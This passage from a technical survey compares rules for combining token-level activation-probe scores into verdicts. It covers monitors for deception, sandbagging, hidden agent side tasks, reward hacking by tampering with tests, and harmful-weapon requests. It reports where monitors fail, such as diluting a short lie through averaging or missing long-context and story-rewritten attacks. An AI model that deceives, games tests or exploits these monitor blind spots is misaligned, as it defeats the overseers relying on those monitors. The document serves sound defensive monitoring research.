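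| Test data | Last token: AUC and TPR at 1% FPR | Mean: AUC and TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes, similar to training data | 0.885, 31% | 0.962, 40% |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.687, 2.5% | 0.737, 2.3% |
| Sycophancy, similar to training data | 0.976, 86% | 0.928, 60% |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.879, 20% | 0.802, 1.8% |

The study attributes the reversal to where the evidence appears. Whether a situation is high-stakes depends on the whole text, but the sycophantic and candid replies start with the same words and differ only near the end, so averaging dilutes the difference. Logistic regression probes gave AUCs in the same order, though with a smaller gap for sycophancy.

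On real high-stakes conversations, the mean has the higher AUC, but both probes miss more than 97% of the targets at an FPR of 1%. On arithmetic, an AUC difference of 0.077 goes with an elevenfold difference in TPR.

The best choice of tokens can vary even between similar tasks. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which classifies text about environmental, social and governance matters, using the last token worked best on the environmental task but not on the other two.

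### Last token, mean and maximum compared

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared scoring a text by its last token, by its average activation, and by its highest-scoring token. They tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on telling true answers from false ones and on telling positive reviews from negative ones.

| | True or false answers | Positive or negative reviews |
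|---|---|---|
| AUC with the last token | 0.957 to 0.969 | 0.968 to 0.983 |
| Change with the mean | −0.016 to −0.007 | +0.006 to +0.015 |
| Change with the maximum | −0.101 to −0.051 | −0.078 to −0.043 |

Averaging gave small gains on reviews, but they were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm there because sentiment is expressed throughout a review.

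The losses under the maximum are much larger, but the test was uneven. Sadeghi and Becker refitted the probe for the mean, while for the maximum they applied the weights fitted at the last token to every token. They conclude that a probe fitted at the last token does not transfer well to other positions, and that a probe fitted on all positions might do better. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* supports this reading. It trained comparable networks for the mean and the maximum, and the maximum had the higher AUC in all twelve combinations of model and dataset on false statements.

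### Apollo's deception probes

Apollo Research published its deception probes in 2025, and much of the later work on averaging tests them or copies their design. Apollo's researchers took true statements and presented each one to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after one to be deceptive. They trained a logistic regression probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received.

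Natarajan and colleagues, who reused the design, explain that the training data omits the last five tokens of each statement. A truncated reply such as "The blue whale is the…" could still end truthfully or falsely, so the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction rather than the truth of the words. Each remaining token is a training example that takes its response's label. Training this way should favour a diffuse signal, because the honest and deceptive texts are identical and only the context differs.

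Apollo scored each new response by averaging the probe's scores over the response's tokens. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on test sets that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety tests. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat, the probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

Apollo's researchers found that the probe gave ordinary chat much lower scores than honest responses in the deception scenarios, and inferred that the probe may partly detect text related to deception. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on ordinary chat could therefore give far more on honest conversations about fraud or secrecy.

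The researchers also described aggregation failures, in which the token scores looked sensible but their average was misleading. For instance, a response with one deceptive sentence among many honest ones could get a low average and be classified as honest. This is an example of the concentrated case in real data. A better probe would not necessarily fix it, because the probe had already given the right tokens high scores.

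The same design gives much weaker results on smaller models. On Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues obtained an average AUC of 0.689 over ten datasets, with individual results from 0.374 to 0.984. On Apollo's role-playing data, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports 0.706 for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.964 for Apollo's 70-billion-parameter model. It gives model size as a plausible reason for the difference.

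### Full averaging against narrower readings

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, tested whether other ways of reading Apollo's probes would work better. Their main options were:

- the average over the full response
- the highest token score in the response
- the average over the response's critical claim
- the score at the final token of the answer to a follow-up question, such as "No" after "Are you deceptive?"

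One of the five datasets was built specifically to defeat full averaging by mixing deceptive claims with many honest ones. Full averaging was still the best method that used only the probe scores. Across the five datasets, it had an average AUC of 0.94 and caught 97% of deceptive responses at a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on control data. Methods that relied on a single token did worse.

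Parrack and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deception well in whole responses but poorly in individual statements. We would expect this pattern in the diffuse case. If deceptive intent slightly raises scores throughout a response, averaging over only the critical claim discards most of the evidence.

The two headline figures describe different ROC curves, because the FPR is measured on control data, while the AUC compares deceptive responses with honest ones in the test datasets. A single curve with a TPR of 97% at an FPR of 1% would have an AUC of at least 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.96, which is more than 0.94. The FPR among the honest test responses must therefore be higher than 1% in at least some datasets.

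### Reading the answer to a follow-up question

A follow-up question gives the probe a short, standard span to read, however long the original response is. The monitor adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to a copy of the conversation, supplies "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and reads the activations there. Because the monitor supplies the answer, the method doesn't depend on the model answering honestly.

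The evidence on reading a probe after a follow-up question is mixed. Apollo reported good results with a probe trained on role-playing scenarios, but Parrack and colleagues found that follow-up readings did worse than full averaging. A probe trained on the words of factual statements may be unsuited to a one-word answer.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes for this kind of reading. They built 76% of their 163,016 transcripts by adding follow-up questions to existing conversations. In tests, they scored both possible answers and subtracted one score from the other. If the subject of a conversation raises the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No" equally, the subtraction removes that effect, whereas a plain average would keep it.

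They used the method to monitor agents in two collections of simulated tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, where some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. They posed the monitor's question after every tool call, so the probe classified individual steps of a run. It had to separate harmless steps from all steps taken once the side task had started. The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the strongest language models that judged the agents' actions from text.

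The wording of the question mattered. On SHADE-Arena, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. On BashArena, where runs were longer, they needed to ask directly about a hidden side task to avoid false positives. That is a weakness in a monitor meant to catch unexpected misbehaviour, because its operator has to know what to ask about. The strongest probes were also larger than Apollo's linear probes and were trained on much more data, so the results do not show how much the follow-up question contributed.

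### How much the choice of tokens matters

In one large comparison, the choice of tokens had hardly any effect on AUC. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, and tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 71.0% and 0.3%.

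These percentages compare different sets of tokens, such as the first five, the first ten or all but the last five. The researchers always used the mean, so the percentages do not show how it compares with the maximum or any other rule.

A share of variance also depends on which options the researchers included. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions but compared only five choices of tokens. Some of the instructions were for behaviour that is not deceptive, such as joking, so a wide spread among the resulting probes is unsurprising. The result is good evidence that someone building a probe of Apollo's type should work on the training instructions first, but weak evidence that the choice of tokens is unimportant when a probe is applied to responses in a new format.

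The effect can be large in that situation. In a September 2026 experiment, a researcher trained probes on Apollo's role-playing data and tested them on its sandbagging data, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers to test questions. The probes ranked the responses backwards, with AUCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on five small models. The difference in format might have caused this, since the role-playing responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging responses are structured answers to multiple-choice questions.

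To test this, the researcher replaced each of 912 sandbagging responses with one standard sentence that gave the same answer. The researcher then compared the original and standard versions on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaging token scores over either the whole response or its last four tokens.

| Tokens averaged | AUC, original responses | AUC, standard sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
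| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same change of format raised one AUC and lowered the other. The two changes in AUC differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). After the researcher corrected an error in how the code divided the training conversations into turns, the difference was 0.395.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of averaging, because the researcher fitted a separate probe for each choice of tokens, so the weights changed along with the span. The standard sentence also removed the reasoning that had justified many of the labels, so it is unclear whether a "deceptive" response was still deceptive. The position of the answer, the length of the sentence and the missing explanation could each have caused the change, and the researcher did not test them separately.

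The results may also reflect the make-up of the data. The dataset a question came from predicted the labels by itself with an AUC of 0.946, and the probes may have relied on the same information. The opposite changes did appear within each dataset, but some groups were small, with only 21 deceptive examples in one and 29 honest examples in another. The main test covered one model, and in an earlier trial on Gemma 2 9B the standard sentence barely changed the AUC for whole responses.

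Neither choice of tokens produced a usable detector. With the standard sentence, both AUCs were below 0.5, so both probes still tended to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

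## Maximum, top-k, counting and window rules

The mean misses 92% of the deceptive responses in the concentrated case at an FPR of 1%, so a user who expects short lies inside long answers may prefer a rule that depends mostly on the highest scores. But under such a rule, any harmless token with a high score can cause a false alarm.

### The rules and their formulas

In the table, s₁ to sₙ are the token scores in text order, and s₍₁₎ to s₍ₙ₎ are the same scores sorted from highest to lowest.

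| Rule | Score of the response |
|---|---|
| Maximum | s₍₁₎ |
| k-th highest score | s₍ₖ₎ |
| Mean of the top k | (s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎) ÷ k |
| Count above t | the number of tokens with sᵢ > t |
| Maximum of a rolling average | the largest average of m consecutive scores |
| Maximum of an exponential average | the largest eᵢ, where eᵢ = γsᵢ + (1 − γ)eᵢ₋₁ |
| Softmax weighting | the sum of wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) ÷ the sum of exp(sⱼ/T) over all tokens |
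| Attention weighting | the sum of wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(aⱼ) over all tokens |

Flagging a response when at least k tokens score above t is the same as flagging it when the k-th highest score is above t. Varying t with k fixed can give a different ROC curve from varying k with t fixed.

Softmax weighting gives a score between the mean and the maximum. A very high temperature T gives all tokens nearly equal weight, so the score is close to the mean, while a T close to 0 gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring token. In the earlier example, one response has nine tokens at 0 and one at 5, and the other has ten tokens at 1. The even response scores 1 at every temperature. The uneven one scores 0.62 at T = 20, 1.16 at T = 5 and 4.71 at T = 1, so it ranks higher only when T is below about 6. Doubling every token score has the same effect on the weights as halving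 T, so a temperature is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

In attention weighting, aᵢ comes from a second set of learned weights applied to the same activation, so the probe can learn to give weight to tokens that are informative but not suspicious in themselves. The research group EleutherAI tested a version with several such sets of weights, called heads, and a learned preference for early or late positions. On one collection of datasets, an eight-head probe was mostly more accurate than a mean probe. On another, it was not clearly better than reading the last token. An attention probe can in principle match that simpler rule by putting all its weight on the last token, but training does not always find the simpler rules that a flexible one includes.

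Taking the maximum over activations before applying a linear probe can give a different score from taking the maximum of the token scores, whereas the order does not matter for the mean. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* takes the maximum of each activation dimension across tokens, so the result can combine values from many different tokens. This worked best on the paper's social and governance tasks.

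### How token false alarms add up

Suppose a user flags a response if any token scores above t, and a harmless token does so with probability f. A harmless response of n independent tokens escapes only if all n tokens stay below t, so

response FPR = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 500, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, so a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless tokens would flag almost every harmless 500-token response.

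To get a response FPR of 1%, the user needs a token FPR of 1 − 0.99^(1/500), which is about 0.002%, or one harmless token in 50,000. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, the threshold has to rise from 2.33 to 4.11.

Only the extreme left end of the token-level ROC curve matters at such a threshold. In the concentrated case, the AUC of raised tokens against harmless ones is 0.998, but a raised token exceeds the threshold of 4.11 only 46% of the time. The maximum still detects most deceptive responses because each has five raised tokens, and all five stay below the threshold only about 5% of the time.

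Dependence between tokens usually makes the compounding less severe. If scores came in blocks of ten identical values, a response of 500 tokens would have only 50 independent chances of a false alarm, and a token FPR of 1% would flag about 40% of harmless responses. The response FPR for n tokens cannot be more than n times the token FPR, whatever the dependence. A token FPR of 0.002% therefore guarantees a response FPR of at most 1% for 500 tokens, provided the estimate of the token FPR is right.

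That estimate is hard to make because few datasets reliably represent the highest one in 50,000 scores, and real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution. It is safer to set the threshold using whole responses. The user computes the maximum score of each response in a calibration set of harmless responses, kept apart from training and testing, and sets the threshold so that 1% of those maxima exceed it. This accounts for the dependence between tokens without requiring a model of it.

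### The running example under four rules

The table compares the mean with the maximum and two top-k rules (k = 5) for the same two cases. The figures for the mean of the top five are approximate.

| | Mean | Maximum | Fifth-highest score | Mean of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a 1% FPR | 0.104 | 4.11 | 2.80 | 3.1 |
| Concentrated: AUC | 0.74 | 0.998 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |
| Concentrated: TPR at 1% FPR | 8% | 95% | 83% | over 99% |
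| Diffuse: AUC | 0.999 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Diffuse: TPR at 1% FPR | 98% | 2% | 9% | 7% |

The mean and the maximum give almost opposite results from the same token scores. In the diffuse case, a rise of 0.2 hardly changes the highest of 500 scores, which varies much more than that between harmless responses.

The shapes of the ROC curves differ most at a low FPR.

| FPR | Concentrated, mean | Concentrated, maximum | Diffuse, mean | Diffuse, maximum |
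|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 79% | 92% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 8% | 95% | 98% | 2% |
| 10% | 35% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 20% |

The ROC curve rises almost vertically from the left edge when the rule suits the signal, but starts close to the diagonal of random guessing when it does not. In the diffuse case, the maximum rule's AUC of 0.66 comes mostly from thresholds that would flag a large share of harmless responses.

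The mean of the top five beats the maximum in both cases. In the concentrated case, it uses all five raised scores and averages out some of their noise. The fifth-highest score does worse there because a single low score among the five raised tokens can lower it, unless a harmless token scores high enough to take that token's place.

These results depend on k matching the number of tokens whose scores are raised. If deception raised only one token's score by 4, the maximum would catch 46% of deceptive responses at an FPR of 1%, and the fifth-highest score would catch only 4%. A user who doesn't know how long the suspicious passage will be can't choose k from the token AUC and needs examples of deceptive responses, ideally with lies of different lengths.

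Counting with a low cutoff behaves more like the mean. About half of the tokens in a harmless response score above 0. Flagging responses with at least 277 such tokens flags 0.9% of harmless responses, 88% of deceptive responses in the diffuse case and under 2% of deceptive responses in the concentrated case. The count ignores how large each score is but still reflects the small shift that all 500 tokens share in the diffuse case.

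Medical imaging has the same trade-off. A tissue slide may yield tens of thousands of image tiles, of which only a few contain a tumour. In *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020), Gildenblat, Ben-Shaul and colleagues propose multiplying each tile's score by the classifier's certainty and picking the tile with the highest result. They measure certainty by running the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and checking how much the score varies.

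They tested the idea on groups of 100 images of handwritten digits, where a positive group contained exactly one 9. With 200 to 300 training groups, their rule tended to do better than the maximum, the mean and attention weighting. With 350 to 500, attention weighting did about as well as their rule, and sometimes slightly better. The rule may help with false alarms caused by unstable scores, but it would not remove those that the classifier makes consistently.

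### Windows and the order of tokens

Window rules average neighbouring scores before taking the maximum, so their result depends on the order of the tokens, unlike the results of the mean, maximum and top-k rules.

In the concentrated case, suppose the five raised tokens are adjacent and the user averages scores over windows of five tokens. The average of five harmless scores has a standard deviation of 0.45, and a threshold of 1.84 keeps the response FPR at or below 1%. The window covering the whole false statement averages about 4, so the user catches nearly every deceptive response.

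If the five raised tokens are far apart, each one lifts the windows around it by only 0.8. Each of these 25 windows then has about a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, so the user catches at most about 26% of the deceptive responses. The plain maximum catches 95% in either arrangement.

Averaging scores over a window protects against isolated spikes. With a threshold of 4.11, one harmless token with a score of 6 triggers an alarm under the maximum rule. In a window of five tokens, it adds only 1.2 to the average, which is usually too little to trigger one. A longer window protects better against spikes but dilutes the scores of short lies, as averaging over the whole response does.

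An exponential average is similar, but each score loses weight gradually instead of dropping out after m tokens. With γ = 0.1, a new score enters with a weight of 0.1, and that weight falls by 10% with each further token. This method is convenient while a model is writing because the monitor stores only one number, whereas a rolling average needs the last m scores.

### A monitor that needs twenty hits

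*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, November 2026) reports results for both tokens and responses, so the two can be compared. Ustaomeroglu and Qu studied a coding model that could pass its tests by tampering with how they were run. They trained a monitor on the activations of an early version that almost never cheated, then applied it unchanged to a later version that cheated often after further training. The monitor is a small neural network that uses information from earlier tokens, so it is more complex than a linear probe.

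The test set had 553 responses from the later version, 278 of which contained a hack. Three variants of the monitor had token AUCs of 0.990, 0.994 and 0.995. Ustaomeroglu and Qu scored each response by its twentieth-highest token score, which gave all three variants a response AUC of 0.997.

The verdict rule flagged a response if at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main variant caught all 278 hacked responses and wrongly flagged 14 of the 275 others, a false positive rate of 5.1%. The rule is described as exploratory, so 5.1% is a rough estimate of the rate on new responses.

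Ustaomeroglu and Qu used different thresholds for classifying single tokens and for counting hits in a response. Their main monitor's token cutoff was 0.5. They also tested a linear probe, whose scores are on a different scale, with cutoffs of about 7.5 for tokens and 14.8 for responses. They chose the probe's token cutoff to balance missed tokens against false positives, and its response cutoff to match the main monitor's token false positive rate.

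That token FPR was 0.265%, or 1,190 of 449,708 harmless tokens in the validation data. The test responses averaged about 1,600 tokens, so at this rate a harmless one should have about four false hits. If the hits were independent, the chance of 20 or more would be below one in ten million, but 14 of 275 responses had that many.

Two things could explain the difference. First, the token FPR may have been higher on the test responses, because the validation data consisted of synthetic text written by another model and read by the early version. It would not have to be much higher, since a rate of about 0.8% would be enough to produce 14 false alarms even with independent hits. Second, the hits do not appear to be independent. In the examples that Ustaomeroglu and Qu print for all 14 responses, the high scores are mostly bunched in passages about a hack or a shortcut, whereas independent hits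 would be scattered over the text. When one token in such a passage scores high, its neighbours tend to as well, so requiring 20 hits gives much less protection than a calculation that assumes independent tokens would suggest.

Ten of the 14 responses contained passages that a language-model judge had marked as related to hacking. In one, the model decided on a hack in its reasoning but stopped before it wrote any code. The labels for whole responses came from fixed rules that searched only the final answer, so this response was labelled harmless. In others, the model considered a hack and rejected it. Whether those flags are errors depends on whether the user wants to detect hacks or thoughts about hacks. The remaining four contained similar language, such as a proposal to return the same answer every time.

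The token AUC does not reflect these false alarms because the token test omitted many of the hardest cases in the response test. For the token test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu excluded passages where the model only considered a hack, as well as any passages the judge had marked in harmless responses. They included every token when they scored whole responses.

### Six rules on high-stakes conversations

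In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six aggregation rules for recognising high-stakes conversations. The rules were the mean, the maximum, the last token, the maximum of a rolling average over 40 tokens, softmax weighting with a temperature of 5, and attention weighting. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations on synthetic conversations, then tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records, requests for dangerous help and tool use by agents.

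Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with only small differences between them. The last token did consistently badly. The maximum and the rolling maximum were also weaker, except on a set of medical dialogues, where they nearly matched the best methods. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of its text, while in the medical dialogues a few specific words may be enough. This fits the distinction between the diffuse and concentrated cases, but the medical set had only 86 dialogues, so the exception is weak evidence.

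Each of the six rules had its own trained probe. This comparison is a fair way to choose between combinations of probe and rule, but it does not show how much of the difference would remain if all six rules were applied to the same token scores.

The choice between the three leading rules mattered less than the difficulty of the task at a low FPR. The attention probe had an average AUC of 0.916 on the test sets. At an FPR of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model that read the text caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes should not act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using the probes as a first filter at an FPR of 20% to 40%, then checking the flagged conversations with a monitor that uses more compute.

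### Smoothing and weighting during training

A rule for turning token scores into a verdict can also shape what the probe learns, most clearly in monitors that have to act while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system includes a linear probe that scores each token as it appears. An alarm at any point counts as a detection, so the verdict in effect depends on the maximum of a running score.

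Each training label applies to a whole exchange between a user and the model. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange is therefore also labelled "harmful", and training penalises the probe for correctly giving that opening a low score.

Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one spike could not decide the outcome. They also weighted the training penalty at each position by the exponential of the averaged score. Positions with low scores then add little to the penalty, so the probe can score a harmless opening low even in a harmful exchange. High scores in a harmless exchange are penalized heavily, which is appropriate when one false alarm is enough to stop the response.

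These weights combine penalties during training, and the probe still produces a separate score at each token. The softmax weighting in the table of rules instead combines the token scores into one score for the response.

The researchers tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get round a model's safeguards. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, then measured the share of attempts that succeeded. The probe let through the most attempts with neither change, fewer with either one, and the fewest with both. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer ones did worse.

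They also tried training on the highest score reached so far, which is closer to the rule in use, but this worked less well than the weighted penalty. Under a maximum, only the highest-scoring position affects each training step, so the probe learns nothing directly from the rest of the exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues used an exponential average to produce the final scores in all of these tests. Their comparison therefore shows that smoothing and weighting improve training, but not which rule is best for verdicts once a probe is trained. Sadeghi and Becker provide limited evidence on this. In addition to applying a last-token probe to every token, they tried the maximum with a direction computed from average activations. This second method never did better than reading the last token, but its direction, like the last-token probe, was fitted for a rule other than the maximum.

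A threshold set on ordinary conversations may give more false alarms on other subjects, as with Apollo's deception probes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate language-model classifiers did.

### Harmless text on the same subject

Technical terms are a likely cause of such false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes trained with a maximum or softmax rely too much on a few high-scoring words, which also appear in harmless expert discussions. The paper keeps the 16-token windows but trains the probe on the mean of the eight highest window scores and adds a penalty for uneven scores in harmless examples.

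On biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the new design had an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.974 for the design of Cunningham and colleagues. Its TPR at an FPR of 1% was about 36% higher in relative terms. Most of the practical improvement was at low FPRs, a part of the curve that hardly affects the AUC.

To measure that part, He and colleagues mainly report the area under the ROC curve between FPRs of 0.1% and 10%, with the FPR on a logarithmic scale. The table gives this low-FPR area for Llama-3.1-8B on two tests, which are separating dangerous requests from harmless chat about chemistry and separating high-stakes from low-stakes medical records. The medical records are one of the datasets that McKenzie and colleagues used.

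| Design | Harmless chemistry chat | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Softmax weighting | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Attention weighting | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Maximum of attention-weighted windows | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Smoothing and weighted penalty | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mean of the top eight windows | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The mean scores lowest on chemistry and second highest on medical records, while the top-eight design scores highest on chemistry and next to last on the records. The probes for the two tests had different training data and read different parts of the model, so only the order within each column is meaningful. He et al. give two possible reasons why designs like theirs do worse on high-stakes data. The definition of "high stakes" is vague, and the texts are much shorter, at about 300 tokens instead of 3,000.

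The choice of harmless examples in a test can affect scores even more than the choice of rule, and it can hide differences between rules. When most of the harmless examples were ordinary chat, the maximum of attention-weighted windows had a low-FPR area of 0.93 on biology, close to the top-eight design's 0.96. When all the conversations, harmful and harmless, were about biology, the same two designs scored 0.20 and 0.68.

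He et al. also tested the change to the top eight windows without the extra penalty. Averaged over the chemistry tests, it raised the low-FPR area on all three models, from 0.789 to 0.810 on Llama, from 0.735 to 0.755 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.764 to 0.776 on Gemma 2 9B. But the gain on Llama was smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs, which was 0.028.

Eight high-scoring windows are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because neighbouring 16-token windows share 15 tokens and eight consecutive windows have nine in common. One cluster of technical terms can therefore raise all eight scores, much as one passage about a rejected hack can supply 20 high-scoring tokens. A stricter rule would require windows that don't overlap, but even that would not help with long expert conversations in which such terms appear throughout, and He and colleagues report that their probe still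 does worse on such dialogues.

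## Why length moves the curve and the threshold

The examples so far mostly compared responses of equal length, usually 500 tokens. In practice, a user may apply one threshold to both a one-paragraph answer and a 50,000-token agent transcript. Length changes the distribution of scores for harmless transcripts under most aggregation rules, so the same threshold can give very different false positive rates at different lengths.

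### One threshold at four lengths

Suppose a user of the maximum rule sets a threshold that flags 1% of harmless 500-token responses. A harmless response of 5,000 independent tokens goes unflagged only if all ten of its 500-token stretches stay below the threshold. The chance of that is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the FPR is about 10%. At 50,000 tokens, the FPR is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. These rates don't depend on the distribution of the token scores.

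The mean drifts in the opposite direction. Its noise shrinks as responses get longer, so a threshold set at 500 tokens is too strict for longer responses and too lenient for shorter ones. If a threshold gives an FPR of α at n₀ tokens, then at n tokens

FPR = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

where z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top α of a normal distribution (2.33 for 1%). Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive this formula for detectors of AI-written text, many of which also average scores over tokens.

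The table shows the results of applying both rules to independent, normally distributed scores. The TPRs are for the concentrated case, where five tokens have their scores raised by 4, after the user has reset the cutoff for each length.

| Tokens | Maximum: FPR at 4.11 | Maximum: cutoff for 1% FPR | Maximum: TPR at that cutoff | Mean: FPR at 0.104 | Mean: cutoff for 1% FPR | Mean: TPR at that cutoff |
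|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 3.54 | 99.7% | 23% | 0.329 | 69% |
| 500 | 1% | 4.11 | 95% | 1% | 0.104 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 4.61 | 80% | 0% | 0.033 | 2% |
| 50,000 | 63% | 5.07 | 54% | 0% | 0.010 | 1% |

Resetting the cutoff restores the intended FPR, but short lies are still harder to find in longer responses, because their scores have to exceed those of more harmless tokens under the maximum and are averaged with more of them under the mean.

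A diffuse signal instead gets easier to detect as the transcript gets longer. If every token's score is raised by 0.2, the mean reaches a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 1% with about 250 independent tokens (((2.33 + 0.84)/0.2)²). If neighbouring tokens are correlated as assumed earlier, it would need about 2,250.

The cutoffs for the maximum, unlike the FPRs, depend on the distribution of scores. With normal scores, the cutoff rises by about 0.5 for each tenfold increase in length. With a Laplace distribution of the same variance, which has more extreme values, it rises by about 1.6. A user who calibrates on short responses and extrapolates with a normal curve could therefore set the cutoff for long responses much too low.

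The mean's drift also depends on the average harmless token score being the same at every length. Janga and Zhan set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200-token passages and applied them to 10-token passages. One detector, Binoculars, then flagged 29.4% of human-written passages, not far from the 36% that the formula predicts. A detector based on average log-likelihood flagged only 1.0%, because its average score for human text was much lower in short passages (−5.48 against −3.46). A probe could behave the same way if it tends to score the opening of a response lower than the rest.

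### An AUC from length alone

Length can also make a useless probe look informative. Suppose a probe's scores have nothing to do with deception, and every token score is an independent draw from one distribution. A bad response has m tokens and a harmless one has n. The highest of all m + n scores is equally likely to belong to any of the tokens, so it falls in the bad response with probability

AUC under the maximum = m/(m + n)

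If bad responses have 300 tokens and harmless ones 100, the AUC is 0.75. If the lengths are swapped, the AUC is 0.25, and a probe with some signal could appear to have none. When lengths vary, the AUC is the average of m/(m + n) over all pairs of bad and harmless responses, where m is the number of tokens in the bad response and n is the number in the harmless one.

The full ROC curve for this useless probe is

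TPR = 1 − (1 − FPR)^(m/n)

With 300 tokens against 100, the TPR is 27% at an FPR of 10%, but only 3% at an FPR of 1%. So length differences of this size inflate the AUC much more than they help a user who can tolerate few false alarms.

The mean can have the reverse problem. If bad responses have 100 tokens and harmless ones have 400, a useless probe with normally distributed token scores has an AUC of exactly 0.5. However, the mean scores of bad responses have twice the standard deviation, so 12% of them exceed the threshold that flags 1% of harmless responses. A researcher who checked only the AUC would miss this effect of length.

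Summing token scores instead of averaging them ties the result to length even more directly, unless the average token score is zero. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses such a sum to tell which of two versions of a model wrote an answer. Removing the linear effect of length changed almost every AUC for single answers by at most 0.01, but one fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

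### Gemini probes on very long prompts

Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini, published in January 2026, shows how large these effects can be. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They made the long prompts by adding public code repositories to short requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The original attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens, so this is an extreme version of the concentrated case.

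The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error,

weighted error = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where each e is the error rate on one dataset and each w is its weight. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. The validation data consisted of short attacks and short ordinary prompts. With these weights, lowering the threshold pays off only if each extra percentage point of false alarms catches at least ten more points of attacks. No long prompts influenced the choice.

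The table shows the results at those thresholds. The variants based on the maximum take the highest token score for each head (a set of learned weights) and add those scores.

| Probe | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Linear, maximum of an exponential average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
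| Attention weighting | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Attention weighting in training, maximum in testing | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Maximum in training and testing, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of attention-weighted windows | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention weighting, long prompts included in training | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

Comparing the two linear probes comes closest to isolating the effect of the aggregation rule, because the researchers trained both for the mean and changed the rule only afterwards. The probe missed almost every long attack when it used the mean. Switching to the maximum of an exponential average caught almost all of them, but also flagged more than one in eight harmless long prompts.

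False alarms rose less with length than they would have if token scores were independent. For the probe that flagged 1.88% of short prompts and 43.97% of long ones, a long prompt was about as likely to trigger a false alarm as a set of 30 independent short ones. The long prompts were probably much more than 30 times as long, so either the high scores must have clustered or the added code must have scored lower than ordinary prompts.

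Kramár and colleagues selected the probe with attention-weighted windows for further work. Its ten-token windows are short enough to prevent most of the dilution. The probe wrongly flagged ten of 812 harmless long prompts, and its miss rate would correspond to seven of 231 attacks. It did much worse on other data, missing 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

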